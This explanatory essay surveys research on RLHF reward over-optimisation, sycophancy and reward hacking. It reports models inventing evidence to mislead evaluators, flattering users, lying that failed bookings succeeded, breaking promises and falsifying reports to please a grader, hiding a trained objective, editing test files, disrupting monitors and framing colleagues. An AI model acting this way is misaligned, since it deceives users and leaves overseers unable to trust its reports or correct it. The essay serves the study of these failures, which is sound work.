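Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF would teach models to mislead people without anyone intending it. In one task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs.

For the questions, the researchers trained two policies, one against a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and the other against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too little human data on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest unit tests. In their pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

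They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and electronics students to judge the outputs, with bonuses for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
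|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the errors.

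Before RLHF, the model often argued for one option and then concluded in favour of the other, or cited evidence that made no sense. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. In one answer it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator gave them as the reason for agreeing. The coding model wrote tangled programs after RLHF that were hard to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program that the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% but failed the first test that a student wrote.

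Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's activations. It had been nearly perfect at spotting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

The experiment does not support the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models deceptive, though it is often cited as proof. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports a re-run by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll. They found that the training code had cut the passages to about a tenth of their length. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from what was left. The reward model's input did not include the passage. In the re-run with the original set-up, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

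Chandna and his colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the Chatbot Arena reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the trial with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense programs.

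In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team says that popular training software commonly cuts text short. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The critics are right that this isn't standard practice. But the two experiments together suggest that training favours persuasion when the policy can't work out the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it. That was usually the situation in the original experiment, so the policy could only raise its score by arguing better. Once the policy could find the answer, it learned to do that instead. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness in a comparison run, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. People do ask chatbots questions that are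 too hard for the model to answer and for a labeller to check, but neither experiment shows how common this is in real training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found high satisfaction ratings alongside misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the highest rating. In a simulated marketplace, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

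### Telling people what they want to hear

The best-studied exploit of human judgement is sycophancy, in which a model seeks approval by agreeing with users or flattering them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised an argument or a poem more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

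To find out whether people's preferences encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used these features to predict which response people chose. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also tended to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

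Optimisation can turn a small preference for agreement into a large one. If people choose the agreeing response 56% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores it higher by $\log(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the reference model's odds of agreeing by $e^{0.24/\beta}$. If the reference model agrees 10% of the time and the two responses are otherwise equally good, the policy agrees 55% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 93% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$.

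In practice the responses differ in other ways too, and these may outweigh the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the general condition, which comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Let $s$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's view and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the share of responses that do. As the penalty weakens, this share changes at the rate

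$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{d(1/\beta)} = \operatorname{Cov}(s,r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid s=1] - \mathbb{E}[r\mid s=0]\big)$$

The covariance rule for quality also applies to agreement. At the start of training, sycophancy rises if the reference model's agreeing responses score higher on average than its other responses, and falls if they score lower. Labels biased towards agreement therefore need not make a model more sycophantic if agreeing responses tend to be worse in other ways that labellers notice.

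Sharma and colleagues saw mixed effects when they optimised against the preference model behind Claude 2, a reward model trained partly on human judgements and partly on an AI's. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 32, two of three kinds of sycophancy decreased. During reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of the user's mistakes both increased. All these kinds of sycophancy were already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

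The reward model did much worse against persuasive falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write convincing responses that agreed with each one. The Claude 2 preference model scored these responses above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

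Crowdworkers also preferred the helpful correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had no internet access and didn't hold the mistaken belief. Someone who does hold it would presumably be more likely to prefer a response that agrees with it. This matters when developers train on feedback from users instead of paid labellers.

### Learning from a thumbs-up

Carroll, one of Wen's critics, accepts that optimising for users' reactions is riskier than optimising for paid annotators' ratings, and had helped lead an experiment on that risk. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without a separate reward model. Although the chatbot started out with safety training, within a few rounds it was encouraging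 simulated users to take drugs or commit violence if they had said they wanted to. It also learned to tell users that a flight booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because users who heard about an error tended to give a thumbs-down.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy clients respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those clients and encourage them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else, so a spot check of average conversations would have found nothing wrong. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data improved scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harm. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

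These users were very easy to tell apart from the others because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. A language model simulated the users' feedback, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. The experiments show what this kind of training can do when some users reward harm and the model can recognise them, but not how many real users are like that.

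A real case came five months later, when OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

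The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.1 points lower than the honest one's. If the weights shift to 0.65 and 0.35, it is 0.05 points higher, and stronger optimisation makes the policy flatter more.

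OpenAI launched the update because trial users had liked it, even though its expert testers were uneasy. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not yet added that work to its release checks. The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users seeking direct harm, so a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users would pass them.

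By the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over problems with personality, honesty or reliability, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, said that using thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

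OpenAI published no reward curves, so outsiders can't tell whether the update was over-optimised in the strict sense. The thumbs signal may have predicted users' ratings quite accurately. If so, the mistake was treating users' immediate reactions as a measure of what was good for them, which a more accurate reward model would not have fixed.

### Is RLHF still the main cause?

Newer research questions how much of today's sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They used three benchmarks, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it adopts the user's opinions, and how often it flatters users or avoids challenging them when they ask for advice. The scores below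 are averages over the three models.

| What the benchmark measures | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Adopting the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattery and avoidance in advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning made by far the largest difference, reducing one kind of sycophancy and increasing the other two. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning came in OLMo 3's last stage, which used programmed checks, when its rate of adopting users' opinions went from 81.8% to 93.5%.

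These results are good evidence against blaming preference training for everything, but weaker evidence about over-optimisation. The three models learned from comparisons through DPO or a similar method, and none was deliberately pushed past its peak against a separate reward model. The fine-tuning data may also carry the effects of earlier RLHF, since developers often include answers written by existing chatbots, which is how OpenAI's goblins spread from one model to the next.

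Other evidence is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in pretrained models and another that did not find it in OpenAI's. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it.

How much labellers reward agreement seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one in three preference datasets. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples annotators in five countries to study differences in values.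 Much of the preference for agreement came when the user was right. But when users made unfounded moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with a language model as the judge. They chose values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, policies whose grading instructions stressed these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than policies whose instructions played them down. When they picked values at random, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

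They found a larger effect without any training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality was someone else's, while long, neutral analytical text slightly lowered it. A test that leaves out profiles and past conversations could therefore underestimate how sycophantic a chatbot is with its regular users.

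## Does learning to exploit a reward spread to other misconduct?

When a model learns to flatter users or pad its answers, the problem is much more serious if it changes how the model behaves elsewhere. The model might learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, and so exploit grading errors that didn't appear in training. It might also misbehave in ways unrelated to the reward, such as sabotaging the people who oversee it.

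A model can learn a narrow habit of cheating without developing a general drive to seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. A model that does have this general drive still behaves well wherever its grader rewards good behaviour.

### A model taught to exploit reward models

The experiment closest to preference training began at Anthropic in 2025, when Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams of people to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

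The researchers first fine-tuned Llama on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. The researchers then collected responses to ordinary chat prompts, some of them written under an instruction to maximise a reward model's score. Instead of scoring the responses with a real reward model, they used a language model to count how many biases each one exploited. They then used DPO to train Llama to favour responses with high counts over responses with low ones.

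The researchers excluded five biases from DPO by discarding any example where the classifier found that one applied. After DPO, Llama exploited those five more often as well. It had already been trained on documents describing them, so it didn't have to discover them. But it had learned to act on that information about reward models even where it hadn't been trained to do so.

A harder test used biases that Llama first encountered in its prompt. The researchers showed it several news articles, one of which said that reward models score a certain feature highly, such as bullet points, and then asked about a different article. A model that aims to please reward models should start using bullet points, and should do so more than if the article had said that a mathematician likes them. Llama showed only a small difference between the two cases, well within the margin of error. In Anthropic's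 original model, a version of Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence for a general aim to please reward models is therefore moderate for the Claude model and weak for Llama.

Whether the exploitation spread also depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses, Llama exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than before. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where the response ignored a held-out bias that could have applied. Imitating those examples would teach the model to ignore the bias. DPO trains the model only on the difference between two responses, so it would teach nothing about a bias that neither used. If this is right, small flaws in data filtering can determine whether an exploit spreads.

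The researchers had to train Llama specifically to hide its objective before its confessions dropped almost to zero. One of the 52 supposed biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to responses admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour, so a model that consistently pursued high scores would have denied any such effect. Yet after DPO, but before this training, an automated interviewer could still get Llama to confess. In one conversation, Llama explained that reward models gave higher scores to answers ending in film recommendations.

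### Setting the grader against the developer

Sheshadri and colleagues set out to build a model that exploits rewards. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI looked for the same tendency in models not designed to have it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on about 9,000 synthetic documents each. The first copy's documents stated that OpenAI's automated code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while another authority, such as the users, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents stated the reverse. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on these preferences.

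Both copies then wrote code. Let $R_1$ be the share of programs with comprehensions from the copy that believes the grader likes them, and $R_2$ the share from the other copy. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model follows the grader rather than its users. A model that served its users would use fewer comprehensions in the first case than in the second, making $\Delta$ negative. Log-odds are useful here because a habit that already appears in 95% of programs can rise by at most five percentage points.

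The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. When they swapped the grader's and users' preferences, the model trained to please graders changed how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The method identified the right authority in nearly all the tests, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users followed the grader's preferences slightly more than the users'. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but also favours their method.

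They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The results changed little between checkpoints when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python problems and less certain on longer programming exercises.

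A preference for loops harms nobody, so the researchers ran the same test on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
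|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents had not taught it to lie. But its honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. The copy that believed the grader valued honesty nearly always kept its word, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

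This is fairly strong evidence that a general aim of pleasing the grader can develop in training and override honesty. But it comes from a single run and short tasks. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents may also change a model in ways the researchers didn't check. They considered several other explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, and concluded that none could account for it.

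They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python problems, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b moved towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the figure rose from 2 to 15 points. None of the documents mentioned editing test files, so learning that exploit had made both models more responsive to an unrelated preference of the grader.

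*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on OLMo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after training with programmed checks, and did not find the trend seen in o3. This was one person's course project, and a null result from this method is hard to interpret. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers needed many attempts to write documents that worked, and they warned that a failure on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents were poor. Still, the OLMo 3 result is a reason not to assume that every training run resembles o3's.

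### Why training might favour a general aim

The covariance rule for how agreement spreads in a policy applies to any trait, such as reasoning about what the grader wants. If $p$ is the share of responses that show the trait and $\Delta r$ is their average advantage in reward over the others, the rule can be rewritten as

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \Delta r$$

so the log-odds of the trait rise in proportion to its advantage. If the advantage stays at 1, a trait found in one response in a hundred reaches half of all responses when $\beta$ has fallen to 0.22. A trait ten times rarer gets there at 0.14. Being rare gives a trait little protection, but a trait that never appears can't grow, and neither can one that earns no extra reward.

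Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Arguments about those pressures have so far been mostly qualitative. For example, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* argues that models score well in many environments by tracking the grader's preferences, so continued training should make them more likely to rely on this strategy.

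Varied training might add to this effect. If developers divide 10,000 training steps equally among 10 kinds of task, a skill that helps with only one kind gets 1,000 steps of practice. If they divide them among 1,000 kinds, it gets 10. A strategy that helps with all of them, such as working out what the grader checks, gets 10,000 steps in both cases. This example assumes that the strategy works on every task and carries over perfectly from one to the next, which real strategies won't do. Careful reasoning carries over too, so varied training should also encourage abilities that developers want.

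When a model has learned the wrong behaviour, the usual remedy is to vary its training, which is a problem if varied training favours reward-seeking. For example, if a model has learned to run to the right when it should collect a coin, developers can move the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* argues that varying the training may not correct a reward-seeker. A model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will score as well as one that does what the developers intended, so training would not favour the second.

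### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

When a model breaks a promise to please its grader, the reward explains the misconduct. But in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests, where cheating on code gained them nothing. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely.

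Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's models or environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open ones. They described the work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They trained two OLMo 3 models and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. A program could pass the tests by solving the problem or by using one of three tricks: producing an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting with a success code before the tests ran, or altering the test report.

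The models learned of these tricks either from a prompt that described them and asked the model not to use them, or from earlier fine-tuning on about 70,000 synthetic documents that discussed them. All four models learned to cheat under most of the KL penalty weights tried when given the prompt, but only the OLMo models did after training on the documents. The table shows how often those models then misbehaved in four evaluations.

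| Model and run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| OLMo 3 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

The 65% rate of framing a colleague is alarming, but the other rates are much lower, and two runs of the same model could differ widely. The judge counted only clear ill intent, such as deliberate harm or seeking power, because the original graders had often mistaken an open model's confusion for malice.

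Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way but with the tricks disabled. The larger OLMo model behaved significantly worse than its control. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because its control had also drifted towards misconduct. The larger model's behaviour had already worsened after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so training on text about cheating may account for some of the effect. Anthropic had seen no such change in its own model. In another set of runs, which mistakenly combined the documents with the prompt, gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat but its overall rate of misconduct fell significantly.

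Learning to cheat on tests can evidently make a model misbehave in other ways, but it doesn't do so reliably. The researchers suggest that the effect might be more consistent in larger models or those with a more firmly established character, and that the three tricks in their study may have been too easy to memorise.

There is no dependable way to prevent the spread. Anthropic had some success with inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable, so that doing it is no longer disobedience. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes this as a partial remedy that can still leave models with undesirable behaviour. Golechha and colleagues tried several such prompts on the smaller OLMo model, with one run for each, and saw no clear benefit. Runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of framing a colleague and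 disrupting a monitor.

Misconduct was more common without a KL penalty, so the penalty seemed to help. But with a penalty weight of 0.02, the smaller OLMo model cheated about as often as with no penalty, and its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the reasoning is much longer than the few lines of code that do the cheating, so changing only the code incurs a smaller penalty. A model that doesn't write down its intentions is harder to catch, so the lower rate of misconduct could partly reflect missed cases. The researchers compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established the effect.

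### Does this carry over to learned rewards?

Much of this evidence concerns models that had good reason to regard what they did as cheating. Prompts that described the tricks also included an instruction not to use them. In one transcript from the o3 experiment, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the model wrote "This is explicit deception" before it broke its promise. A policy that drifts towards longer answers disobeys no instruction and may not represent what it does as cheating, just as a person who wrote at such length wouldn't think of it as cheating.

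Golechha and colleagues think that misconduct spreads when a model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If they are right, an exploit can spread only if the model represents it as bad, so learning to favour long answers, bullet points or mentions of goblins should not lead to other misconduct. Flattery is less clear, because a model that tells a user that a false belief is true might well represent that as lying. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to report that a failed flight booking had gone through, which is plainly a lie.

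Some of the coding models may not have represented their conduct as cheating either. A reader of Golechha and colleagues' post took one of the published models, deleted its reasoning and let it continue. It still cheated in all 20 attempts, which suggests a memorised trick more than a decision. Such shallow habits could explain why the misconduct was so inconsistent, and a policy trained against a reward model with a few simple biases would probably learn them too.

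The rule for how traits spread supports the same conclusion. One reward model usually scores the answers to every kind of prompt, so if it scores long answers higher, writing at length raises the reward on nearly all prompts. A policy with that habit would gain only a small advantage $\Delta r$ from reasoning about the grader. The advantage would be larger where the reward criteria change from task to task, since a fixed habit then works less well than working out what each grader rewards.

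There is little direct evidence from learned preferences. Williams and colleagues' chatbot engaged in severe misconduct with the few simulated users who responded well to harmful encouragement, but behaved properly with nearly everyone else. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread from one personality to the rest of ChatGPT, but the habit stayed the same and no accompanying misconduct was reported.

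Preference training can also change a model's values more broadly. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model strengthened during supervised fine-tuning and weakened during DPO. They could predict the changes during DPO fairly well from the comparison data alone, before any training (a rank correlation of 0.74). The weakening therefore probably reflects what the preferred responses contained, and learned exploitation isn't needed to explain it.

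Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their survey arranges reward hacking in four levels: exploiting surface features such as length, fabricating reasoning, manipulating the judge, and tampering with the tests or tools. They argue that even padding an answer teaches a policy that it can do better by optimising appearances than by doing the task, and that policies move up the levels as they become more capable. The levels are useful for sorting examples, but a policy that pads its answers because padding scored well may have learned only to pad. We would need further evidence to show that it has learned anything about appearances in general. The hidden-objective model comes closest to providing this evidence, but it was first trained on dozens of claims about what reward models score highly.

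Models may need less instruction of that kind in future. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites Anthropic's finding that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it. A monitor reading the model's activations also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Many newer reward models are themselves language models that apply written criteria. A capable policy could guess those criteria more easily than the quirks of a network that outputs a single number.

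The contrastive method could test whether this happens with learned rewards, although the published experiments cover only coding and closely related tasks. Researchers could train a chat model against an ordinary reward model until its answers became too long, then fine-tune two copies on opposing documents. The first copy's documents would state that the reward model now gives short answers higher scores but users prefer long ones, and the second copy's would state the reverse. If the model had only acquired a habit of writing long answers, both copies would keep writing answers of about the same length. If it had learned to seek high scores, the first copy would write shorter answers than the second, despite having been trained on documents stating that users prefer long ones.

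## Is over-optimisation a harmless failure or a route to catastrophe?

Practitioners usually treat over-optimisation as a problem of quality. Lambert, for example, writes that too much of it lowers "the usefulness of the final language model". Some AI safety researchers think the same process could end in irreversible harm once policies are more capable and act in the world. Both groups accept the curves, but they disagree about whether the failure limits itself. The argument that it does has four steps:

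1. Exploits lie far from normal text, so a policy that finds them stops writing competently.
2. People can see that this has happened.
3. Developers then stop the training or retrain the model.
4. Reward models improve, so later ones have fewer of these errors.

If every step holds, over-optimisation poses little danger, because a policy that ends its summaries with "pls halp" is too degraded to carry out a harmful plan. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue posted on LessWrong, an optimist called Simplicia defends a similar position against Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone.

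### How far from normal text are the exploits?

We can use KL divergence to check the first step. If the reference model writes a given kind of response with probability $p$, a policy that writes only that kind can have a KL divergence from the reference model as low as $\log(1/p)$.

| How often the reference model writes this kind of response | KL divergence if the policy always does |
|---|---|
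| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in $10^{100}$ | 230 nats |

The "pls halp" policy had moved about 250 nats from the reference model, so its output was far from normal text. But the two final policies from the same experiment, which people liked, had moved only 14 and 18 nats. That is enough to make a behaviour that appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses appear in every response. Flattery and invented evidence are much more common than that in ordinary text, so a policy can adopt them by moving even less.

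A KL penalty strongly discourages gibberish but only weakly discourages convincing exploits. Developers who rely on it will mostly see convincing exploits, which a model can produce without losing competence. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model's arguments became more coherent while readers became worse at judging them.

Despite its name, the "catastrophic Goodhart" theorem about heavy-tailed errors is weak evidence that over-optimisation leads to catastrophe. The policies that Kwa and colleagues describe are on average no better than the reference model, although an unchanged average could hide a few terrible responses.

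### Would anyone notice?

Simplicia doubts that labellers' mistakes matter much. She points out that a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when noisy labels outnumber correct ones twenty to one, provided that no single wrong label turns up as often as the right one. She asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause "a small performance reduction, rather than … death".

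Her proviso matters because the result depends on how the noisy labels are distributed. If the twenty noisy labels fall evenly on the ten digits, each digit gets two, and the true label brings the correct digit's total to three. With enough examples, the network learns the right answer. But if four of the noisy labels fall on the same wrong digit and the rest fall evenly on the others, that wrong digit has the most labels, and more data of the same kind increases the network's confidence in it.

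Labellers' random mistakes resemble the first case, and their shared misconceptions the second. The reward model behind Claude 2 nearly always scored persuasive falsehoods above plain corrections, so at least some errors are common enough to earn the higher reward.

Studies that use people's ratings as the gold reward can't detect errors that the raters themselves miss. In the summarisation experiment, labellers supplied the training comparisons and also judged the summaries. The curve therefore shows where the reward model diverged from the labellers. If both had been wrong in the same way, the proxy and gold rewards would have risen together and the training would have looked like a success. A chatbot could repeat a widely believed falsehood, cite sources that nobody has time to check, or recommend something whose harms appear ten years later, all without lowering its ratings.

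*Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment that deliberately produced this effect. The reward model imitated a weaker model's judgement of mathematical reasoning but slightly favoured worse reasoning. Selecting by its scores could reduce the share of correct reasoning in a way the weaker model wouldn't detect. The post describes the set-up as unrealistic, because real reward models are rarely adversarial in this way and best-of-n doesn't reproduce the dynamics of training.

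Researchers can avoid the problem by holding back a better measure than the one used in training. Wen and colleagues did this by comparing hurried readers' judgements with answers known to be correct. Nobody has such a measure for questions too hard for every available expert, which are among the questions people would most like a very capable model to help with.

Simplicia replies that a mismatch between what a model was trained to do and what people wanted must show up in its behaviour under some conditions. Doomimir answers that those conditions may not be safe, and compares the model to a con man who repays a five-dollar loan in order to borrow more. So far Simplicia's view has held up reasonably well, since researchers did eventually find the copying, the flattery and the invented evidence. But they found each by measuring something other than approval, and nobody can tell from a list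 of detected failures how many remain undetected.

### Can developers try again?

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a good example of the third step working. Some users had received harmful advice, but OpenAI could still withdraw the model within days.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a broader case for optimism in "AI is easy to control". They argue that developers have far more control over a neural network than anyone has over a human brain, because developers can inspect and adjust all of the network's weights. Training can directly change the parts of a network that contribute to bad behaviour, whereas a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it. Steven Byrnes writes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

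Being able to adjust every weight helps only if the training signal rewards the right behaviour. When a reward model scores an exploit highly, training strengthens whatever produced it just as precisely. Byrnes also objects that even an easy technical solution might not prevent disaster, because competition and poor coordination could keep developers from using it.

*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, another reply to the essay, argues that nobody could "thumbs-down, retrain, and try again" after a fatal mistake. This is true, but it is unclear whether a policy's first serious failure would be fatal, or whether smaller failures would come first and give enough warning. All the documented failures of RLHF have been small enough to study afterwards.

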